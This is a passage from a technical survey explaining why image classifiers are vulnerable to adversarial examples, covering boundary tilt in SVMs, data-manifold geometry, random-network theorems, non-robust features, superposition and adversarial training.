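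Tanay and Griffin investigated why training would tilt a boundary, using linear support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to find a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. An SVM's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary. On MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle between this vector and the line joining the class means was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weak regularisation, the SVM fitted nearly every training digit, but test error rose and the weights looked like random noise.

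Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task in which the left half of each image is noise and the right half is all black or all white. An SVM learned to ignore the noisy half, so changing its prediction required a visible change to the right half. They then replaced 5 percent of the images with pure noise. A regularised SVM's boundary tilted by only 3 degrees, but an unregularised SVM's boundary tilted by 87 degrees to fit the noise images. Barely visible changes could then fool the unregularised SVM. They suggest that similar overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable.

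One of their own results counts against overfitting as a full explanation. They rescaled the digits so that every principal component had equal variance, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. The resulting SVM had a test error of only 1.5 percent, but changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could make it misclassify digits. Test accuracy did not reveal this weakness because the rescaling had hugely magnified directions in which the digits had almost no variance.

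The SVMs on MNIST never tilted along directions in which the training digits had no variance. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't have a component that none of them has. An SVM would therefore not learn the two-value example, though it is possible in principle.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. If so, adversarial changes should point towards the other class after such training, which would explain why they look more meaningful to people.

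### How much of the neighbourhood the training data cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that each class has its own manifold and that an attacker can start from any point on it. A classifier is then robust to changes of length ε only if it is correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training checks only balls of radius ε around the training examples. They prove that these balls can fill very little of the tube. For N examples on a flat k-dimensional manifold of volume A in d dimensions, the proof goes as follows:

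1. Let V_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The N balls together have a volume of at most N · V_d · εᵈ.
2. At each point of the manifold, the tube contains a ball of radius ε in the d − k perpendicular directions. The tube's volume is therefore at least A · V_(d−k) · εᵈ⁻ᵏ.
3. Dividing the first volume by the second shows that the balls fill at most a share (N εᵏ/A) · V_d/V_(d−k) of the tube.
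4. The ratio V_d/V_(d−k) is roughly (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), which approaches zero as the codimension grows.

In one experiment, the two classes are parallel squares with sides of 20, a distance of 2 apart. The 450 training points form a grid, spaced so that every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. With a codimension of 500, balls of radius ε = 1 around the training points fill at most 0.7 percent of the tube, the region within ε of the squares.

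That small share makes the problem look worse than it is. In high dimensions, nearly all of a tube's volume is close to its outer surface, so balls that fall slightly short of the surface miss almost all of the volume. With 1,682 training points, no point on the squares is more than 0.5 from an example. The balls fill at most 2.6 percent of the tube of radius 1, but they contain the tube of radius √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, whatever the codimension. A network that was correct throughout the balls would withstand every change of length up to 0.87 to a point on the squares.

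In the experiments, adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew, and adding training points helped most when the codimension was low. This suggests that at high codimension, the networks also made errors inside the balls around the training points, where adversarial training was supposed to prevent them.

### Nearest neighbours and the number of examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. For the parallel squares, one can work out how densely the examples must lie. Suppose an attacker moves a point on one square by ε towards the other. If the nearest example on its own square was at most δ away, it is now at most √(ε² + δ²) away. Every example on the other square is at least 2 − ε away. The label is therefore correct if

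δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

A classifier that is correct only inside balls of radius 1 around the examples needs a denser sample, with δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). For k-dimensional squares, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, which is 1,024 times when k = 20. Neither condition depends on the codimension.

This comparison is a worst case for the ball-based classifier, which may output anything outside the balls. Networks usually extend their labels more smoothly. On the parallel squares, though, the nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust at every codimension, and adversarially trained networks were less robust even with many more examples.

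The MNIST comparison is less fair to the network because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed the adversarial examples to fool it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, these examples reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero, while a nearest-neighbour classifier was 78 percent accurate on them. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier also fooled its target, and the altered digits began to look like the target class.

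In another experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two concentric circles in a plane as the classes, with 1,000 training points on each. As they added dimensions outside the plane, ordinary networks became steadily less robust. At a codimension of 500, 93 percent of adversarial changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. More than 99.9 percent of random directions would be too, so the angles aren't evidence that adversarial changes favor leaving the manifold.

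High codimension doesn't affect every classifier this way. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, and a linear SVM needed almost the same change per pixel to misclassify 99 percent of them. (They also added slight noise to every pixel, so the enlarged digits did vary a little in the new dimensions.)

### The best boundary depends on the norm

For two concentric spheres, the boundary farthest from both in the ℓ2 norm is the sphere midway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare it with the set of points equally far from both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm, and prove that this second boundary's ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most 0.033 by their formula, compared with 0.15 for the midway sphere.

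One paper concludes that no decision boundary can be optimally robust in every norm, and uses this to explain why an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was only 35 percent accurate under ℓ2 attacks.

The sphere midway between the two data spheres is an optimal boundary in both norms by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's measure, the smallest distance from the data to the boundary, so this example doesn't establish a general trade-off between the norms. Along a diagonal, where all the coordinates are equal, the data spheres are only 0.3/√500, or 0.0134, apart in the ℓ∞ norm. No boundary can be more than half that distance, 0.0067, from both spheres, and the midway sphere achieves this maximum. There could still be a trade-off in average distance, or for other data.

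Robust boundaries can also require larger networks. In a plane, a ReLU network's boundary consists of straight segments. Separating concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 takes at least three segments. Keeping the boundary more than 0.9 away from both circles takes at least eight, and a margin of 0.99 takes at least 23. For spheres in d dimensions, the number of linear regions needed grows exponentially with d if the required margin is close enough to the maximum.

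### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a deep network's decision boundary runs alongside the data manifold almost everywhere. In a three-dimensional picture of this model, the manifold is a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with images of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. The boundary is a second, nearly horizontal sheet that almost coincides with the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect to wind between the two classes. The boundary has shallow dents, so it passes just below each cat image and just above each guacamole image.

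They argue that training favours this shape because it is easier to learn. A random initial boundary passes above some parts of the manifold and below others. Each training step pushes the boundary past misclassified examples, mostly at right angles to itself, so it moves towards the manifold. If the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dents are enough to classify the examples correctly, and the boundary doesn't have to wind between tightly mixed clusters.

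The model would explain several observations:

- Adversarial changes are small because the boundary is just above or below each image.
- They look like noise because they point away from the manifold, and so not towards real images of the other class.
- They have similar lengths for different images because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the manifold.
- Adversarial training can reduce accuracy because it requires deeper dents, and therefore a more sharply bent boundary.

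Shamir and colleagues also use it to explain an experiment on mislabelled adversarial images that others had attributed to non-robust features.

They tested the model's prediction about direction on synthetic images with a known manifold. To make the images, they turned random codes of 128 numbers into images of 3,072 values, and they assigned the two labels with a linear rule on the codes. They then divided the length of an adversarial step by the length of its on-manifold part. This ratio is about 4.9 for a random step. For adversarial steps, it was 32.8 when the codes passed through trigonometric functions and 18.1 when they passed through polynomials, so these steps pointed mostly off the manifold. When the mapping from codes to images was linear, however, the ratio was 1.0001, so the steps lay almost entirely within the manifold.

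For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They measured two ratios, shown in the middle columns of the table. The first is the length of an adversarial change divided by the length of its on-manifold part. The second is the distance an attack needs when it must stay on the manifold divided by the distance it needs without that restriction. The last column gives the value of both ratios for a flat boundary whose direction is unrelated to the manifold.

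| Dataset | Length ÷ on-manifold part | On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance | Expected for an unrelated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 3.64 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 5.70 | 6.48 |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial changes lay more along the manifold than chance would predict. Only the CIFAR-10 network was more vulnerable off the manifold than it would be if its boundary were unrelated to the manifold, and the difference was small. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves like their linear case because a linear classifier can do well on it, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result. The autoencoder may overestimate the manifold's dimension, but correcting this would raise both the expected and the measured ratios.

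They also found that the on-manifold part of a change contributed only 8 percent of the change's effect on the scores for MNIST, 4 percent for CIFAR-10 and 2 percent for ImageNet. This adds little evidence, because for a change along the gradient of a linear score, a part with 1/5.59 of the length contributes 1/5.59², or 3 percent, of the effect.

The curvature measurements are also hard to reconcile with the model. A dent around an image would make the boundary bend along the manifold. But Fawzi and colleagues found that the difference between two photographs lies mostly outside the subspace in which the boundary bends most, even more than chance would predict. The dents may be too shallow to show up in these measurements. The model also gives each pair of classes a single "up" direction, so it would need further bends to produce the fifty directions that Paiton and colleagues found around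 CIFAR-10 images.

Shamir and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to CIFAR-10 training images early in training and then stayed at about the same distance. This agrees with their account of how the boundary forms, but a boundary with dents and a steep, tilted boundary could both have the same average distance from the images.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that part of this picture holds for a simple network. It has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and the output

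N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

The sign of N(x) determines the label. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian number with variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The training data all lie in a flat subspace P, which leaves ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it.

Gradient descent changes each wᵢ only by adding multiples of training inputs. Every training input lies in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on the output for inputs in P, but it does affect the output when an attacker moves an input off P. An SVM has no such leftover weights, so it didn't tilt along the directions without variance.

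At any input in P, if k hidden units are active, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The argument is short. The perpendicular part of the gradient is a sum of k random vectors, each with ℓ entries of variance 1/d, multiplied by ±1/√m. Its squared length is therefore typically about kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees half of that.

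For CIFAR-10-sized inputs in a 216-dimensional subspace, with half of the units active, the typical length is 0.68. If the output is 5 (99.3 percent confidence), a linear estimate puts the boundary about 7 away. That is much less than 55, the length of an input whose values are around 1, but many times more than the changes of less than 0.5 that fool naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks. Leftover random weights of this size could therefore explain only a small part of those networks' vulnerability.

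A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that the label changes nearby, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a change that provably works. They add up the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors, with a sign that depends on uᵢ. Moving in this direction strengthens the active units that push towards the other label and never strengthens those that support the current one. The direction is the same for every input in P, apart from its sign, so this is a kind of universal perturbation. Its length is at most

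8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units that push towards the other label.

The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units with the CIFAR-10 figures. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units push towards the other label and the output is 5, the perturbation length that the theorem guarantees is over 200, while the longest diagonal of the cube is 55. The theorem is valuable for the mechanism it identifies and for showing how the distance scales when d is very large.

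The mechanism suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. If the initial weights have standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√d. Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With d = 3,072, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to reach the same guarantee.

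In experiments with a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased the distance from the digits to the decision boundary, both for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace. The distance within the subspace hardly changed, and that distance limits how much robustness smaller initial weights can add.

The linear synthetic experiment suggests that leftover weights don't always have much effect. Its images also lay in a flat subspace, yet the off-manifold part of the adversarial step was only 1.4 percent as long as the on-manifold part. This is consistent with the theorem, which puts no upper limit on the gradient within the subspace.

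Real photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Training can adjust the weights in every direction in which the images vary, even slightly, and images on a curved manifold may vary in every direction. Melamed and colleagues describe extending their result to curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Errors on the manifold

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for them with generative models. They knew the manifold of one dataset, FONTS, exactly because they made it by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a generator for each class to approximate the manifold.

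They first ran an ordinary ℓ∞ attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each altered image. On FONTS, this was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The random baseline again explains most of this, because a random change to a 784-pixel image has only about 9 percent of its length along a six-dimensional manifold of shifts, rotations and other transformations.

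The on-manifold attack encoded an image as a short code, changed each number in the code by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and used a generator to turn the code back into an image. Each generator produced only one class, so the true label should have stayed the same. Successful on-manifold attacks were harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more. The changes were also meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

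Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As more training data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, especially on FONTS and EMNIST, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the networks were adversarially trained. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, since they are inputs that could occur in the data. Training on them also improved accuracy on unperturbed images, most clearly on FONTS, where the generator was exact.

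The conclusion is less certain where the generator is poor. Many of the altered faces were unrealistic, so some of these "on-manifold" examples were probably off the true manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also found that on-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the decision boundary than typical samples, but farther from it than typical generalisation errors.

The two concentric spheres are the clearest case of errors on the manifold, because the attack never left the sphere. But each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one perpendicular direction, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that even a very large sample covers such a sphere sparsely. Their circles, by contrast, were one-dimensional and densely sampled, with up to 500 perpendicular dimensions, and the networks there were vulnerable off the manifold. For one architecture,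 more training data removed the errors on the spheres, but data confined to the manifold can't correct errors in directions where the data never vary.

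## Predictive features, random weights and the bias of training

When data are confined to a surface, a network's boundary can lie close to them but doesn't have to. Its position also depends on which patterns in the images predict the label, on the architecture and its initial weights, and on which of many accurate networks training finds. Researchers have attributed adversarial examples to each of these factors and, in 2025, to the way networks pack information into their hidden layers.

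### Brittle patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to the dataset. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1:

- a feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive
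- a useful feature is **robust** if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible
- a useful feature is **non-robust** if the attacker can remove or reverse this correlation

Suppose each image has two values, (0.51, 0.70) in one class and (0.49, 0.30) in the other. Both values predict the class perfectly, but an attacker who can change each by 0.03 can make the first indicate the wrong class while hardly affecting the second. In a classifier with the score (x₁ − 0.5)/0.01 + (x₂ − 0.5)/0.2, both values contribute equally to the score, and the boundary is about 0.02 from each image in the ℓ2 norm. If the classifier used only the second value, the boundary would be 0.2 away. Both classifiers label every image correctly, so training for accuracy alone doesn't favor the second.

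### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use non-robust features:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns a target to each original class.
3. They changed the image slightly to make the network assign it to the target class.
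4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label, which usually looks wrong to a person.
5. They trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
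|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-rule version, a network that learned only what people see in the images would do worse than that, because it would learn the wrong label for every class.

For example, if the fixed rule swaps the classes of the two-value images, (0.51, 0.70) becomes (0.48, 0.67) with the label −1, and (0.49, 0.30) becomes (0.52, 0.33) with the label 1. A network that relies on the first value learns the correct rule for ordinary images, while one that relies on the second learns the opposite rule.

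So the short path to the boundary runs at least partly along a direction that separates real images of the two classes. This direction can still be almost perpendicular to the data manifold, since images may vary very little along it. The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images, though five is a small sample.

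### Changing the images to make a network robust

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from a randomly chosen image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a given training image. They gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy and substantial robustness on the original test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

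The same results appeared when the new network had a different architecture, so it can't simply have copied the old one's weights. But the images came from a robust network, and the new network may have learned to imitate its behaviour. The experiment shows that changing the data can move the boundary, but not that one could find the right change without first training a robust network.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case with two Gaussian classes, which have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions with little variance. In their analysis, adversarial training keeps the means but replaces each variance s with

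s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ depends on the budget. In the two-value example, let the values have standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.2 within each class. The most accurate classifier then weights the first value 80 times as heavily as the second, and its boundary is 0.0125 from the class means. With 1/λ = 0.01, the second value gets 3.6 times the weight of the first, and the boundary is 0.195 away. Accuracy falls from 98.7 to about 84.5 percent, because the robust classifier makes little use of the better predictor.

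### Adversarial examples without useful features

Published replies limited these conclusions. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. The boundary can therefore also be close in directions that carry no useful information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than predictive features. Neither experiment establishes how many of the fifty or more directions in which the boundary is close to a CIFAR-10 image carry useful information about the class.

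Gabriel Goh examined whether the altered images also contain traces of robust features. When the targets are random, the attack on the two-value images also moves the second value slightly towards the target, and a network could learn from this shift. Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is a less plausible explanation in the fixed-rule version, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

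### Why random networks have nearby boundaries

A small change to the input usually flips the output of a network with random weights, even though the network has learned nothing from data. Such a network is no better than guessing, so "adversarial" here means only that the label changes.

For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖ away. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so the distance is about ‖x‖/√d. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to networks of the form

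f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

with k hidden units, random signs aᵢ, an activation function ψ, and weights wᵢ whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/d. For an input of length √d, the argument runs as follows:

- Each wᵢ·x is a standard normal number. The k terms have random signs, so they add up to about √k, and the output is about 1 in size.
- The gradient is a similar sum of vectors of length about 1, so its length is also about 1.
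- For smooth ψ, the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.
- A single step of length about 1 along the gradient, or against it, therefore changes the output's sign.

With ReLU units, the squared output and the squared length of the gradient both average 1/2. A linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary then has a median of 0.67, while an input with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has length 55. Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for such networks, the same adversarial direction, Σ aᵢwᵢ, works for every input, and only its sign depends on the input.

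Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had proved a similar result for networks whose layers shrink rapidly. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered a wide range of deeper networks. The theorems place conditions on the architecture but hold for any fixed non-zero input, so they don't depend on the distribution of the data.

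| Theorem | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, ReLU | Fixed | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the previous one as d grows |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth units | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer | From about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) |
| Bartlett and colleagues, ReLU | Fixed | The narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest |

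*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result for one hidden layer to other activation functions.

The condition that Bartlett and colleagues use is stricter than it looks, because their proof raises the logarithm of the widest layer's width to the power of 240 for one hidden layer and to higher powers for deeper networks. If the widest layer has 3,072 units, the logarithm is about 8, and 8²⁴⁰ is about 10²¹⁷. The theorem therefore describes how distances scale in enormous networks but guarantees nothing about networks of ordinary size.

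Extreme depth removes adversarial examples from random networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if a random ReLU network with d inputs has at least d³ layers of suitable width, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost the same for all inputs of equal length. Each layer reduces the angle between two inputs. An angle of 90 degrees shrinks to about 71 degrees after one wide layer and 60 after two, until all inputs point in nearly the same direction at the last layer. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so d³ is about 29 billion layers.

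### From random networks to trained ones

The distance ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square of the input values, which is about 0.5 for CIFAR-10 photographs with values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.1 fooled Paiton and colleagues' naturally trained ResNet-50 on nearly half of the images, so the network's boundary was several times closer than the random-network scale. For 224 by 224 colour photographs, 1/√d is 0.26 percent, not far from the 0.19 percent change that DeepFool used to fool GoogLeNet.

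Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits, with images scaled so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of the 1,000 digits they tested. The random-network scale is roughly right in two of these cases, but trained weights aren't random, and the theorems don't explain why training would preserve the scale. In the network that Melamed and colleagues studied, the leftover random weights don't grow with training, so as the output rises, the boundary moves farther away in directions off the data subspace.

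### When training prefers the fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training itself can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists for the same data. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The m training inputs have length √d, and no two of them point in nearly the same direction.

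If the inner product of any two different training inputs is at most c·d in absolute value, for some c below 1, a network with m hidden units can classify every training input correctly, and changing the network's label for any of them takes a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d/4. This network has one hidden unit per training example, and each unit is active only near its own example.

Gradient flow finds something different. Earlier work had shown that once the network fits the training data well enough, its weights approach, up to an overall scale, a solution of the first-order conditions (called KKT conditions) for this problem:

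minimise the squared length of all the weights, subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where N is the network's output. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such solution is fragile if both classes make up at least a fixed share of the data and

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

where p is the largest inner product between two inputs. One vector, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, then changes every training label when subtracted from one class and added to the other. Its length is at most of order √(d/m), for fixed class shares.

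Their simplest example has d training inputs, each with a single non-zero value, √d, in a different position. The first half belong to class 1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks with d hidden units both output exactly 1 or −1 on every example:

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of hidden unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Constant of each hidden unit | −1 | 0 |
| Squared length of all weights | 2d + 4 | d + 1 |
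| Change that brings the output to 0 | √d/2 | at most √2 |

For d = 3,072, the values in the last row are 27.7 and 1.4. The fragile network has smaller weights, so it is better by the criterion that training follows. But in that network every example lies exactly on the edge where each of the other hidden units switches on, so a small change can activate the d/2 units that push the output toward the other class. The robust network's negative constants keep those edges far from the examples. A large margin relative to the size of the weights is therefore not the same as a large distance to the boundary, although the two agree for a linear classifier.

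For random inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem's condition allows a training set of only about eight examples. The theorem also applies when only the examples exactly on the margin meet the conditions, but then it guarantees fragility only for those examples.

In experiments with random inputs and random labels, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples, and at least 92 percent of them were on or near the margin. A single vector, much shorter than √d, still changed the labels of all these examples. Its length hardly varied between networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units. The results concern robustness on training data, and the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

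This vector depends only on the training data, so it fools every network that gradient flow might reach. The theorem therefore gives another explanation for both transfer and universal perturbations. The effect doesn't depend on the initial weights, unlike the one Melamed and colleagues attribute to leftover weights.

### Features that share directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Here a feature is a direction in a hidden layer, so the word has a different meaning from the one Ilyas and colleagues gave it. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, the layer's state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

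vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because a natural input activates few features at once, but an attacker can weakly activate many features whose interference adds up.

Suppose an input lists the evidence for four classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. If a two-dimensional layer represents the classes as right, up, left and down, evidence for the third class (left) cancels evidence for the first (right). For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the classifier correctly picks the first class, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for the second. Raising the third value to 0.11 lowers the first class's score to 0.49, so the classifier picks the second class even though the first still has the most evidence.

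Overlap doesn't always cause errors. Three classes whose directions are 120 degrees apart also overlap in two dimensions, but the difference between any two scores is 1.5 times the difference in evidence, so the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as the number of dimensions.

In small linear networks on tasks of this kind, they changed the superposition directly:

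- With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts found no adversarial examples at any budget they tried.
- Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy.
- When they forced one class's direction to be orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone.
- Correlations between inputs made separately trained networks arrange their classes alike. Attacks transferred 5 percent of the time with independent inputs and 98 percent with the strongest correlations.

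The attacks also matched the predicted best direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows that gradient whatever causes the vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with 2 dimensions to 0.16 with 10. Part of this drop follows from the setup, because with a two-dimensional layer both sets of numbers come from multiplying the same class directions by a two-dimensional vector, which limits how much they can differ. The survey *Feature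 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that this analysis of deep networks is correlational and doesn't apply the theory to features in intermediate layers.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition even when the rarity of the features was held fixed.

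They had no way to change superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's state from a few features at a time, and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The more robust networks had lower errors. Images altered by a PGD attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. But a network that has stopped using brittle patterns may have fewer features to store, so less superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

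### Changing one factor at a time

The success of adversarial training is consistent with all these accounts, so it doesn't help us choose between them. They differ more in what they predict when only one factor changes.

| Account | Only the data change | Only the architecture changes | Only the training rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive features | Removing brittle patterns moves the boundary away | Little effect if the network can still learn the same patterns | Helps if the rule penalises brittle patterns |
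| Random weights | No effect before training | Little effect at fixed depth, but extreme depth removes the boundary | No prediction |
| Bias of gradient training | Depends on the number of examples and their inner products | Width has little effect | A rule without the preference for small weights could find a robust network |
| Superposition | Rarer features increase vulnerability, and correlations increase transfer | Wider layers help | Rules that reduce harmful overlap help |

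Ilyas and colleagues got a much more robust network from ordinary training by changing only the images, so neither random initial weights nor gradient training makes fragility unavoidable. Vardi and colleagues' networks were fragile even though they were trained on random labels, where no feature could predict the labels of new inputs, so fragility does not require useful features. Even in those networks, the harmful vector Σ yᵢxᵢ does help to predict the training labels, because it points from one class's training examples towards the other's.

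*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* reports two other changes to the data. Removing the training images that ten shallow networks always misclassified made a deeper network more accurate under attack than removing the same number at random. Networks trained to classify digits also resisted attacks better when they had fewer classes to distinguish, even with the total number of training images fixed. Both findings are weak evidence because the networks were small and the attacks mostly took a single step. The effect of fewer classes fits the superposition account, but it could equally arise because each image has fewer other classes nearby.

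Weight decay could distinguish between two of the explanations. In Melamed and colleagues' theory, it shrinks leftover random weights, which should move the boundary away from the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions in a CIFAR-10 transformer from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation they measured from 0.14 to 0.79, which suggests more harmful interference. That correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not the distance to the boundary. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* varied weight decay and found no conclusive effect on accuracy under attack, which could also happen if the two effects partly cancel.

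## Defences that move or flatten the boundary

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data, whatever put it there. Instead of the loss on the original images, it minimises the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max { L(x + δ, y; θ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, x for a training image, y for its label and δ for the change to the image. During training, an attack approximates the inner maximum.

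### One training step

With PGD as the attack, a step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Add α · sign(∇ₓL) to the image, where α is a step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If the result is outside the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, often 10 or 20.
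4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss on the altered images.

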